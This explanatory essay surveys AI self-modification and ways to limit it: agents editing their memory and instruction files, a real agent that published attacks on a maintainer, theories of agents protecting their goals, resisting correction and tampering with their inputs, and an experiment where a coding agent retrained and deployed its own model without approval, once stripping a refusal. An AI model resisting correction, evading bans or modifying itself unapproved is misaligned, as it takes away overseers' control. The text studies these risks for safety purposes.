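Tallam followed it with a larger pilot that used models from two companies, ten questions and a numerical measure of how far the answers had moved. By this measure, the restored agents kept nearly 80% of the shift. However, their answers were about as far from the originals as those of agents with the edited description and no memory. Tallam concluded that the pilot could not show whether the memory had preserved the edited style or whether extra text of any kind moves the answers. The second explanation looks more likely, because the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers,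 written in advance, and could not have recorded anything about the edited period.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is that of an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. In early 2026 it submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a long blog post attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database, reproduces the agent's SOUL.md. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and it ended with an invitation to edit it: "This file is yours to evolve."

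The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack and did not know when the file's lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI.

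Even if the agent acted alone, nobody has established that it wrote the combative lines. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thought the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others. The case is therefore weak evidence that self-editing makes agents dangerous, but better evidence that a readable file is of limited use when nobody keeps a history of its changes.

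Liu and colleagues observed such edits in a controlled trial that put OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents started with files that were trusting, moderately careful or strict about security. Weaker models read the posts but didn't change their files, while MiniMax-M2.1, the strongest of the four, made many changes. Agents with strict files mostly kept them as they were.

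The edits did not make the agents less safe. Liu and colleagues gave four models a file that one MiniMax agent had rewritten and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for the weakest model and from 23.3% to 13.3% for another, and the other two models each resisted one more attack. The likely reason is that 34 of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts at the time were about safety awareness. An agent could presumably pick up recklessness from its surroundings the same way it picks up caution, and the trial tested only one rewritten file.

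### Whether readable changes are safer

Supporters of freezing the weights can reply that all of these are changes to text or code. People can read a memory or an instruction file, compare it with last week's version and delete whatever they dislike, but they cannot read billions of weights in this way.

The reply is most convincing about deletion. If the operators of a frozen model restore its original instructions and tools and clear its memory, the model receives exactly the input it received at the start. Tallam makes this point about the pilot: an agent with both its description and its memory reset would necessarily behave like the original, apart from randomness in how the model picks its words. Any changes that remained in these experiments after the description was restored did so because the memory was still there.

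Developers can undo changes to weights too, by restoring a saved copy. With text, though, they can remove one bad item and keep the rest, provided they can recognise which item is bad.

Recognizing a change seems feasible when it is written as explicit instructions. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) edited instruction files for agent skills to make agents more or less inclined to seek out passwords and private data. They converted each original and edited file into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a simple model on the differences between the two. The model correctly identified the direction of the edit in 91.2% of 68 pairs, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules. GPT-5.4, given the same task, was right every time.

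These cases were easy, however, because Leshin and colleagues tested a single trait, using edits they had written to change it clearly. The harmful changes in the misevolution studies were much less obvious, and a reviewer could read each one and find nothing to remove. The coding agent's strategies came from fixing bugs, the dangerous workflow only chose the best of three attempts, and many of the misleading memories in MemEvoBench were nearly accurate.

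The text can also change without changing the agent's behaviour. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated world with scarce water and gave each a fixed original profile and a copy that it could revise. The software saved the current profile at regular intervals, whether or not the agent had changed it, creating the kind of history that the MJ Rathbun case lacked. Of 111 moral rules that agents added to their profiles, 27 were about not deceiving themselves. Ng and colleagues warn that such additions do not show that the agents acted differently. An overseer who compares files therefore needs to test behaviour too.

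The overseer also has to find all the text. The OpenClaw agents on Moltbook stored what they learned in six forms: their current context, new notes, log files, changes to program code, SOUL.md and skill files. Resetting one of these leaves the others in place, as when Tallam restored the self-description but not the memory. Outsiders may be able to write to the files too. Leshin and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Cisco researchers changed the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across later sessions and projects by planting instructions in its memory file.

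If operators wipe an agent's memory after every session, they don't have to recognise false lessons, and the agent stays close to the model they tested. But it also loses everything it has learned. To remove only the customer service agent's false lesson about refunds and keep its useful history, someone would have had to notice that lesson among dozens of ordinary conversations. Shao and colleagues traced it in the logs only after the agent's behaviour had changed.

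## Agents that are built not to improve themselves

Designers can let an agent keep learning, rather than wiping its memory, and hold constant only the methods it uses to learn and plan. Arbital calls such an agent "known-algorithm non-self-improving", or KANSI. Its designers build it from algorithms they understand, and it does not modify itself extensively.

The term describes both a design and a strategy, in which the first AI powerful enough to decide how events turn out would be built not to improve itself. Its advantage might come from a very large cluster of computers. In the article's example, an AI runs algorithms similar to deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while people continuously watch its processes and the problems it is working on.

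Such an agent would make several problems in AI safety much simpler. One is reflective stability, which means that an agent's goals and safeguards survive its own rewrites. Another is limiting the agent's dangerous abilities. The case for KANSI rests on three premises:

- People can monitor an agent whose algorithms they understand.
- Such an agent can become powerful enough, soon enough, to be decisive.
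- An agent built not to improve itself will stay that way.

### Monitoring a known algorithm

Methods for inspecting a system usually depend on how the system works. If an AI redesigns itself, its overseers must either invent new methods or show in advance that the old ones will still work. They don't have to do this if the algorithm is fixed, which is the best argument for the first premise.

However, people can know an algorithm without understanding what it has learned, as with the self-referential network described earlier. A participant in the discussion below Arbital's article says that, besides a known algorithm, the AI must have representations that are "reasonably transparent and known", so that people can monitor its thoughts. A large neural network trained by a textbook method could fail that condition. Fixing the algorithm therefore helps to preserve existing transparency but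 doesn't make an opaque system transparent.

### What the agent gives up

Nobody knows how much a KANSI agent gives up by not improving itself. If the gains from self-improvement are large and come early, a less careful project that allows it will reach any given level of capability first. This is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, did not limit its research to KANSI designs.

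In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a project needs only tens of large changes, not billions, to make its earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each, for example, multiply to a more than thirteenfold gain (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). This suggests that an agent that skips those ten improvements would need nearly 14 times as much computing power to keep up, if extra hardware can fully replace better algorithms. A rich company might afford that once, but skipping ten more would raise the factor to about 190.

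Christiano's essay also points to a compromise that would slow progress less. Developers could collect changes until they add up to a 30% improvement, then check and install them together. He estimates that waiting would slow progress by less than 25%. The AI would not be a KANSI agent, because it could still design the changes, but people could inspect each version before it ran.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), and his former student Khurram Javed see a different drawback. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating the approximation. For example, a driver who can remember only a hundred streets does best to remember those in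 the current district and replace them after moving to another, because a driver whose memory froze on the first day would soon get lost.

This argument counts against freezing the weights, but much less against keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Sutton says the ideas behind their own algorithm, continual backprop, can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. People designed that algorithm, so a KANSI agent could run it for years without changing it. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the hypothesis, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. If they are right, continual learning lets the second premise stand but somewhat weakens the first, because what the overseers have to understand keeps changing.

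Learning algorithms that people designed have already made AI much more capable. But developers now also use AI to build later models, so this progress cannot show how capable known algorithms would have made AI without that help.

### The calculator objection

Good intentions are not enough to guarantee the third premise, according to Arbital. People cannot edit the way their brains do arithmetic, so they built calculators. An agent that cannot edit its own mind has the same reason to build an outside aid whenever it would prefer to think differently. The more its thinking differs from how it would like to think, the more it gains from such an aid.

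Suppose a KANSI agent schedules deliveries using a fixed planner that looks ten steps ahead, and also writes software for customers. It could write a program that looks a hundred steps ahead, run it, and follow its recommendations. The agent's planner would be unchanged, but the new program would be making the decisions.

Constant supervision might catch most such cases but could miss some. Arbital suggests that designers may also need corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. They should keep the gap small so that the agent has little reason to look for substitutes. Both require some of the theory of reflective stability that KANSI was supposed to make unnecessary.

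The scheduling program matters because it takes over choices that belonged to the fixed planner. The objection does not make every tool dangerous. A calculator, for example, performs one narrow task, and anyone can check its answers. The agent also needs somewhere to write and run the scheduling program. Designers could remove that ability, but the agent then could not write software for its customers either.

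### A dispute about AI that designs AI

Christiano is probably the critic who sees no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing AI, since his essay makes the same argument about how quickly improvements make earlier work obsolete. Yudkowsky probably wrote the reply, although it refers to "Eliezer" in the third person.

The critic questions what a ban on self-modification adds once people can control the AI they have. If this year's systems are under control, their help in designing next year's systems should not make control much harder. If they start designing successors that nobody wanted, control has already failed, and "it's not like we are losing any more". The critic makes one exception for extremely fast improvement, when a careful project could produce a dangerous competitor inside itself and a local failure could become a catastrophe before anyone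 reacted.

The reply accepts that this kind of scenario is worrying. It adds that AI systems that create new algorithms will probably help "not at all" with keeping the results under control. One example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that achieved some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. On this view, KANSI matters if advanced AI first becomes possible while people can still read a system's representations. A large organisation could then run known algorithms on vast computing power without first working out how to keep a system transparent as it improves itself. The organisation must also be able to forgo improvements that would make the system hard to understand without falling behind a smaller rival.

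The critic is not convinced. People can test whether an AI works better, but they may have to judge for themselves whether it is safer, which could make safety work slower or harder. That is a reason to expect less help from AI, but not to expect none. The critic also grants that keeping the same designs for longer can make control easier, and regards this as another way to trade performance for safety.

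The reply makes a narrower and more defensible claim than the article. A ban on self-improvement extends the time during which existing inspection methods keep working. That extra time is most useful if self-improvement would be fast and current systems are transparent, and of little use if progress is gradual or people already can't interpret the systems.

### Why an agent might want to improve itself

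The calculator objection assumes that an agent would look for ways to think better. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to do so. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". An agent "wants" something here only in the sense that it tends to choose actions that lead to it.

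In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he sets out the argument with a chess robot as his example:

1. The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Once it is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware.
3. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves its play in every later game, so such a change is unusually valuable.
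4. A change that subtly altered its goal would do damage for just as long. It will therefore study itself carefully before changing anything, make its goal explicit and protect it.
5. If its designers forbid it to change itself, the ban stands between the robot and its goal, so it treats the ban as a problem to solve.

Omohundro considers two ways of enforcing a ban on self-improvement and rejects both. Designers could put barriers in the operating system around the program's code, but a powerful system would work to get past them. They could also give the system a revulsion to changing itself, but it might then build other agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add an interpreted layer, a program that runs on top of its own, and improve that instead. He thinks it better to accept self-improvement and make sure that self-improving systems behave well.

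LessWrong's *convergent self modification* reaches a similar conclusion about any agent that chooses actions by their consequences and understands that it runs on code. Such an agent may try to persuade its programmers to change its code, or build a second agent with the code it prefers. It may also hide what it has done.

The argument is strongest for an agent that plans over a long period and understands its own construction. The third step holds only if the benefits of the improvement outweigh the resources it takes and its risk, which is less likely for an agent with little time left to benefit. The fifth step also infers too quickly that an agent that wants something can get it. A chess robot might have good reason to rewrite its program but no means of doing so. Omohundro's argument against relying on revulsion works because he imagines a system that is averse only to editing its source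 code and still values the result. An aversion that also covered helpers and added layers would be harder to get around, but its designers would have to define what counts as a helper or an added layer.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues turned the fourth step, on protecting the goal, into mathematics. An agent in their model scores each possible action by adding up the utility (a number between 0 and 1) that it expects in every future period:

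value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later periods count for less. The formula leaves two things open once an agent can change itself. The utilities could come from its present goal or from the goal it will have after the change. The agent could also predict its later actions on the assumption that it stays as it is, or take into account how the change will affect them. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their answers:

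- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present goal and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A realistic agent uses its present goal and predicts how its changed self will act.

Their chess agent, which found a command for replacing its own goal, shows the difference. Suppose it plays one game per period, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win and 10% when it is indifferent to the result. It has one chance to switch to a goal that always gives a utility of 1, and it will play the current game equally well whether it switches or keeps its goal.

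With γ at 0.9, the same utility in every period adds up to ten times that utility. All three agents therefore value keeping the goal at 10 × 0.6 = 6, but they assign different values to replacing it.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 | Keep |

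The hedonistic agent judges games by its new goal, under which every game is a success. The ignorant agent expects to go on winning 60% of its games, so it is indifferent to changing its goal. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game but foresees that it will later stop trying to win. The later games have a combined weight of 9, and with a 10% chance of winning each, they add only 0.9.

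Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the perfectly satisfied goal is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent between all changes to its later behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original goal.

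The proof of the last result works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the present version after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the present version. An optimal agent will not pick it, and the same reasoning applies to each later version.

*Model-based Utility Functions* had earlier described an agent that would not modify its goal, but this result relied on a rule that the agent changes itself only for a strict increase in value. Under that rule, even the ignorant chess player keeps its goal, because keeping it and replacing it both have a value of 6. This protection is weak, because the ignorant agent would use the replacement command if it also brought a tiny bonus. The realistic agent doesn't need such a rule, and its designers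 don't have to include a penalty for self-modification in its goal.

But the theorem rules out only harmful changes, so the agent may still modify itself in useful ways, such as a rewrite that produces the same behaviour with less computation. The theorem also assumes that the agent already makes the best possible choices. A real agent has limited time and imperfect methods, so it could still gain from improving itself in the way Omohundro describes. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how.

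Another difficulty is that a realistic agent that protects its goal perfectly may resist correction and modify itself to learn less. If its designers specified the goal badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they designed it to revise its goal as it learns what people want, it will prefer to turn off these revisions, because it judges the future by its current goal. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because experiments usually lower its expected score.

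### Agents that control what they see

A realistic chess player might tamper with the program that reports its game results, even if it leaves its own goal alone. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied such tampering and several related problems in two papers, using agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power.

The first, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent an extremely high reward for changing itself into something that can only ever perform one default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility would accept, because no other choice offers as much reward. If the agent accepted because it wrongly believed the offer was real, it would be left with very little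 reward and no way to recover. A realistic agent would therefore protect itself only conditionally, and would give up all its abilities if doing so served its present goal well enough.

The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, adds a "delusion box". This is a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can rewrite. At first it passes everything through unchanged. The paper compares four kinds of agent, mostly with informal arguments rather than full proofs:

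- A reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent sets it to show the observations that count as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent sets it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent does not use it consistently, because the box hides the part of the world that the agent has yet to learn about.

The reward-seeking agent does not need to be sure that the box exists to use it. If *r* is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*), and possibly sooner. For an expected reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%.

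Orseau explained the exception in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). An agent can fake a reward, but it learns nothing new by showing itself what it already knows. He admitted that the 2011 version worked only in worlds without randomness. In a random world, it might mistake noise for information and watch static on an untuned television forever. He and two colleagues were finishing a paper on a version without this fault.

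Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agents' code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code.

This "survival agent" wants to keep its program unchanged, as a ban on self-modification would require, but it is neither safe nor a good learner. It has a reason to prevent people from repairing it, and it may stop exploring. In one imagined environment, one action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

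### Removing the wish or blocking the act

Operating-system barriers, write protection and constant supervision block a goal-directed agent from improving itself but leave its reasons for doing so unchanged. They must therefore work against every method the agent can find, including outside aids. The same is true of a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" (KANSI) agent if the label means only that its designers forbid self-improvement.

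Revulsion stops an agent from wanting to perform a particular act, but the agent still wants the act's result. Realistic value functions go further by removing the agent's reason to make changes that would harm its present goal. The agent still has a reason to become faster or more accurate, and it gains a reason to resist correction. A knowledge-seeking agent has no use for false observations, but a better learning algorithm would presumably help it to know more. An ignorant agent doesn't want to change itself to improve its future performance, or to avoid changes that would ruin it.

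An agent has no reason to improve itself if doing so would gain it nothing it values. This is true of a spam filter, which does not plan, and of a perfect reasoner, which exists only in theory. It can also be true of a myopic agent, which values only what happens within a short fixed period, if that period ends before an improvement would help. An agent that pursues a research goal for months has good reason to want better methods, so its designers would have to rely on barriers and supervision to stop it from modifying itself.

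## Who is allowed to change the system

An agent that has good reason to improve itself still needs some way to write to its own parts. Operating systems already control this with permissions, which record who may read, change or run each file. A ban on self-modification can work the same way, by settling who has write access to each protected part after release. There are three basic arrangements:

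- Nobody may change the part.
- Only people may change it.
- The system may change it, provided each change first passes tests.

Developers can set different rules for who may change each part of a system. They might lock the goal permanently, let only engineers change the weights, and let the system revise its own notes.

### When nobody may change it

A manufacturer could build a model's weights into a chip that can't be rewritten. No attacker or careless engineer could then alter the weights, and the AI would gain nothing by persuading its programmers to try. Test results would stay valid as long as the model received the same kinds of input.

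The drawback is that mistakes become permanent. Suppose the model confuses two drugs with similar names. Its makers can warn users, filter its answers or withdraw it, but they cannot correct it. AI developers should expect to find faults like this late. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, and that some weaknesses appear only under realistic conditions. One such weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

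*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that most agents are static once they are in use, don't learn from their users, and repeat the same failure until people ship a fix. If nobody is allowed to ship one, the failure lasts as long as the agent does. Cai and colleagues want agents to rewrite their own source code, but correcting mistakes only requires that somebody can change the system.

A permanent lock does the most damage when it protects a badly specified goal. The realistic agent described earlier would resist attempts to correct its goal. A lock would block those attempts even if the agent did not resist.

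The makers could still replace the whole model, and anyone who can do that effectively has write access to it, so this amounts to the second arrangement.

### When only people may change it

Medical devices offer a detailed example of the second arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many of these devices may go on sale, so it has had to consider what happens if one changes afterwards. A 2019 discussion paper, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm:

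- A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use.
- An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same X-ray might get a different result next month.

A "locked" algorithm gives the same answer to the same question until its manufacturer updates it by hand. By this definition, a frozen chatbot with persistent memory isn't locked, because a stored note can change its answer.

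The FDA also divides adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm works out how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases in its training data. In the update stage, the new version goes into use. Write access matters most at the update stage, because a device could keep learning without affecting patients as long as nothing installed the new version.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer generally needed a new FDA review for every significant change to a medical device. That is manageable for a device that changes every few years, but not for one that improves every month. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

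The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a plan with three parts. The FDA's December 2024 version of the same document explains them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
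- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining methods, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation, so the engineers who retrain a device cannot simply lower its pass mark when a new version fails.

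### One update to an X-ray reader

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. Under its plan, the company may change the software only by retraining it on new X-rays of adults, including images from other makes of scanner. A new version must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each make of scanner and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of the other X-rays. The plan also requires the company to restore the previous version if radiologists' monthly checks show that the software is finding fewer than 87% of collapsed lungs.

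A year after the launch, several hospitals buy a new make of scanner, and the software starts to miss cases on images from these scanners. The engineers collect X-rays from a number of hospitals, ask radiologists to label them and set some aside for testing. They retrain the model and try version 2 on 1,000 test images, 200 of which show a collapsed lung.

Version 2 finds 184 of the 200 overall, or 92%, but it does badly on the old make of scanner because most of the new training images came from the new make. The engineers add more images from the old make, retrain, and try version 3 on a fresh test set of the same size.

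| Measure | Pass mark | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, new make | At least 90% | 143 of 150 (95%) | 140 of 150 (93%) |
| Collapsed lungs found, old make | At least 90% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| False alarms | At most 8% | 48 of 800 (6%) | 56 of 800 (7%) |

Version 3 passes, so the company installs it, records the change, updates the label and tells the hospitals. The company does not need to ask the FDA again. If it had installed version 2 anyway, it would have deviated from its plan. A deviation can make a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then have the device seized or seek a court order against the company.

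If the monthly figure later falls to 85%, the company must go back to version 1. Doing so removes the fault in version 3 but brings back the problem with the new scanners, so radiologists will have to read those images without help until the engineers find a better fix.

Next, the company wants to offer the software for children. A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA's 2019 paper gives extending a device from adults to children as an example of changing that use. The company therefore has to apply again, however well the software does on children's X-rays.

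A fixed pass mark also prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could take the detection rate from 90% to 80% without any of them failing. US law has a similar safeguard. Manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must use the existing device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. They can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

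The plan works for the X-ray reader because the software has one task and radiologists can usually establish the right answer. A general-purpose assistant can change in many more ways, and often nobody can state a single right answer to test it against. The FDA is still working out its approach to such systems, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

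Other regulators have adopted the idea of approving changes in advance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on such plans for software, which Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes as an attempt to harmonise national rules. Article 43 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which covers more than medicine, requires a high-risk system to be assessed again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

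Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If radiologists came to trust the X-ray reader too much, they might label a scan as healthy because the software had done so, and retraining on those labels would reinforce the software's mistakes. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

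### When the system may change itself after tests

The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs the updates automatically. It recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what these updates may do, and it acknowledges that they make a device more complex to assess. People still choose the tests, but a program checks whether a new version has passed and puts it into use. Researchers in general AI had already tried a more ambitious arrangement, in which the system also generates the changes.

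*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a design called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). An AERA system starts from a "seed", a small amount of code that its designers write. As it gains experience, it builds models of its surroundings and of itself. It keeps adding components and removing those that perform poorly, so the system eventually produces most of its own working program. A prototype learned by observation to hold a real-time conversation with people.

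Nivel and colleagues call AERA's freedom "bounded autonomy" because it has limits of three kinds:

- The mission sets the system's goals and the constraints it must respect.
- The architecture puts some parts permanently beyond the system's reach. The main example is the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could rewrite this part might escape its designers' constraints.
- The system has limited computing power, memory, time and knowledge.

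AERA therefore breaks the fixed-program rule, because it writes much of its own program. It would still comply with the definition based on a list of protected parts if that list contained only its motivations. The prototype is evidence that a system can learn a complex skill by rewriting itself while its goals stay fixed. It is much weaker evidence that the protection would hold in a more capable system, because bypassing its own limits would do little to help a program learn to converse.

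AERA also leaves people with little control after release. Nivel and colleagues wanted the system to run for long periods without its designers. An operator can only give it instructions, which it evaluates in light of what it already knows. If the designers gave it the wrong motivations, the system could not correct those motivations itself, and it might not accept a correction from anyone else.

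One of AERA's designers, Bas Steunebrink, went on to develop a general approach called experience-based AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, presents it as an alternative to mathematical proof, which the Gödel machine requires for every rewrite. Steunebrink has three objections to relying on such proofs:

1. A proof applies to a simplified description of the world and of the constraints. If the machine meets something the description left out, the proof may no longer apply.
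2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of reasoning cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine that demands proof therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules, and its trust may weaken with each generation.
3. Useful changes that the machine can also prove to be beneficial are very hard to find. The search requires either great foresight or an impossible amount of computing.

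Experience-based AI makes very small changes without proving anything about them first. Each change adds to the system and is easy to reverse. A delivery robot might add a rule that a certain street is slow on Fridays but give it little influence at first. If the rule keeps predicting delays correctly, the robot relies on it more. Otherwise, the robot drops the rule and still has its old route planner.

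People control the process mainly by teaching. Steunebrink and his colleagues were working on a curriculum that would set out what to teach an agent, in what order, and how to test whether it had understood. Depending on the results, the teachers would move on, repeat the lesson or redesign the agent, all while it was still weak and its mistakes would do little harm.

Steunebrink's criticism of proofs is sound, but evidence from experience is also incomplete, because it covers only the situations that have come up. Suppose a change causes a dangerous action in one in 10,000 situations. There is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 independent trials would not reveal the problem. Even if a change can be reversed, its effects may be permanent, since deleting a bad rule does not undo what the robot did while following it.

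The teaching plan may also make mistakes hard to correct. Steunebrink wants the agent's values to become constraints that it will protect against "violation and interference". This protects good values if the teachers succeed, but if they make a mistake and notice it late, the agent may treat their correction as interference. Steunebrink said that much work remained on how to teach and test values.

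### Agents that retrained their own model

Experiments by the AI security company Irregular show how a system can end up changing itself without permission. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a setup in which one model powered both an application that translated plain requests into a made-up query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. The model had open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it, and the application and the agent both used the same stored copy.

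The application failed every query in a test set. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training, the weights or deploying a new model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the weights, and testing and training tools, and could deploy a new version.

The agent worked out that the model was causing the errors, trained it further and deployed the new version. This replaced both the model behind the application and the model that would run later copies of the agent.

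Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was an obvious way to fix the application's code. Capable models suggested retraining even without any hint of it in the task or files, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. The experiments show that self-modification can arise from routine maintenance, but not how often it happens in ordinary companies. A coding agent that uses a model on another company's servers normally cannot access the weights.

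The agent's goal was to repair an application, and it changed itself only because it and the application shared a model. Unlike the systems in Omohundro's argument, it did not need to want to improve itself. The narrow no-choice rule would probably not have covered this change, because the agent did not choose it in order to affect itself.

The retraining could do more than fix the queries. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both effects spread to every application and agent that used the shared model.

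An operator who asks for a bug fix may well assume that the agent won't change the model. In this setup, only that assumption protected the weights, because the agent's permissions allowed every step of retraining. The assumption could not restrict an agent that didn't share it. A written instruction not to retrain would have been clearer, but it would still have depended on the agent obeying it.

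Irregular recommends controls on two decisions: whether a task may involve changing the model, and whether the changed model is fit for use. Training and deployment can each be a legitimate part of an engineer's job, but an agent that can do both can make lasting changes that nobody has approved. The FDA's division between learning and updating suggests a simple remedy. An agent could train a separate copy of the model, but only a person could deploy it, after tests the agent could not alter.

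### Stating the claim in a safety case

A developer who says that a system cannot change itself should be able to defend that claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and Lee and colleagues adapt the method to AI.

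"The system cannot alter its parameters" is too vague to serve as a claim. Parameters here means the weights, but the statement could be true of the stored file even if the agent could train a copy and switch the service over to it. Irregular's experiment suggests a more precise version: *While the system is in service, no process that the AI starts, writes or directs can change the approved weights or cause the service to load different ones.*

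The developer can then divide this claim into smaller ones and collect evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's processes cannot write to the approved weights | Permission settings, and attempts by testers to get around them | A successful write |
| The service loads only the approved weights | A comparison with the approved copy at every start | A mismatch |
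| Only named people can approve new weights | Approval records and the settings of the deployment system | A new version without a valid approval |
| The AI cannot act as one of those people | Searches for passwords and keys within its reach | A working password or key |

The argument is that different weights can come into use only if something overwrites the approved file or makes the service load another one. If the smaller claims hold, the AI can do neither. The argument does not depend on what the AI wants or how well it understands machine learning.

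Lee and colleagues distinguish claims based on constraints from claims based on capabilities. A developer could instead try to make a capability claim, that the model isn't skilled enough to retrain itself. This claim would be weak because Irregular's more capable models proposed retraining without prompting, and the developer would need new evidence for each new model. The constraint claim is stronger but still depends partly on capability. An AI that could find an unknown flaw in the permission system might get around the settings, so the testers need to be at least as good as the AI at finding such flaws.

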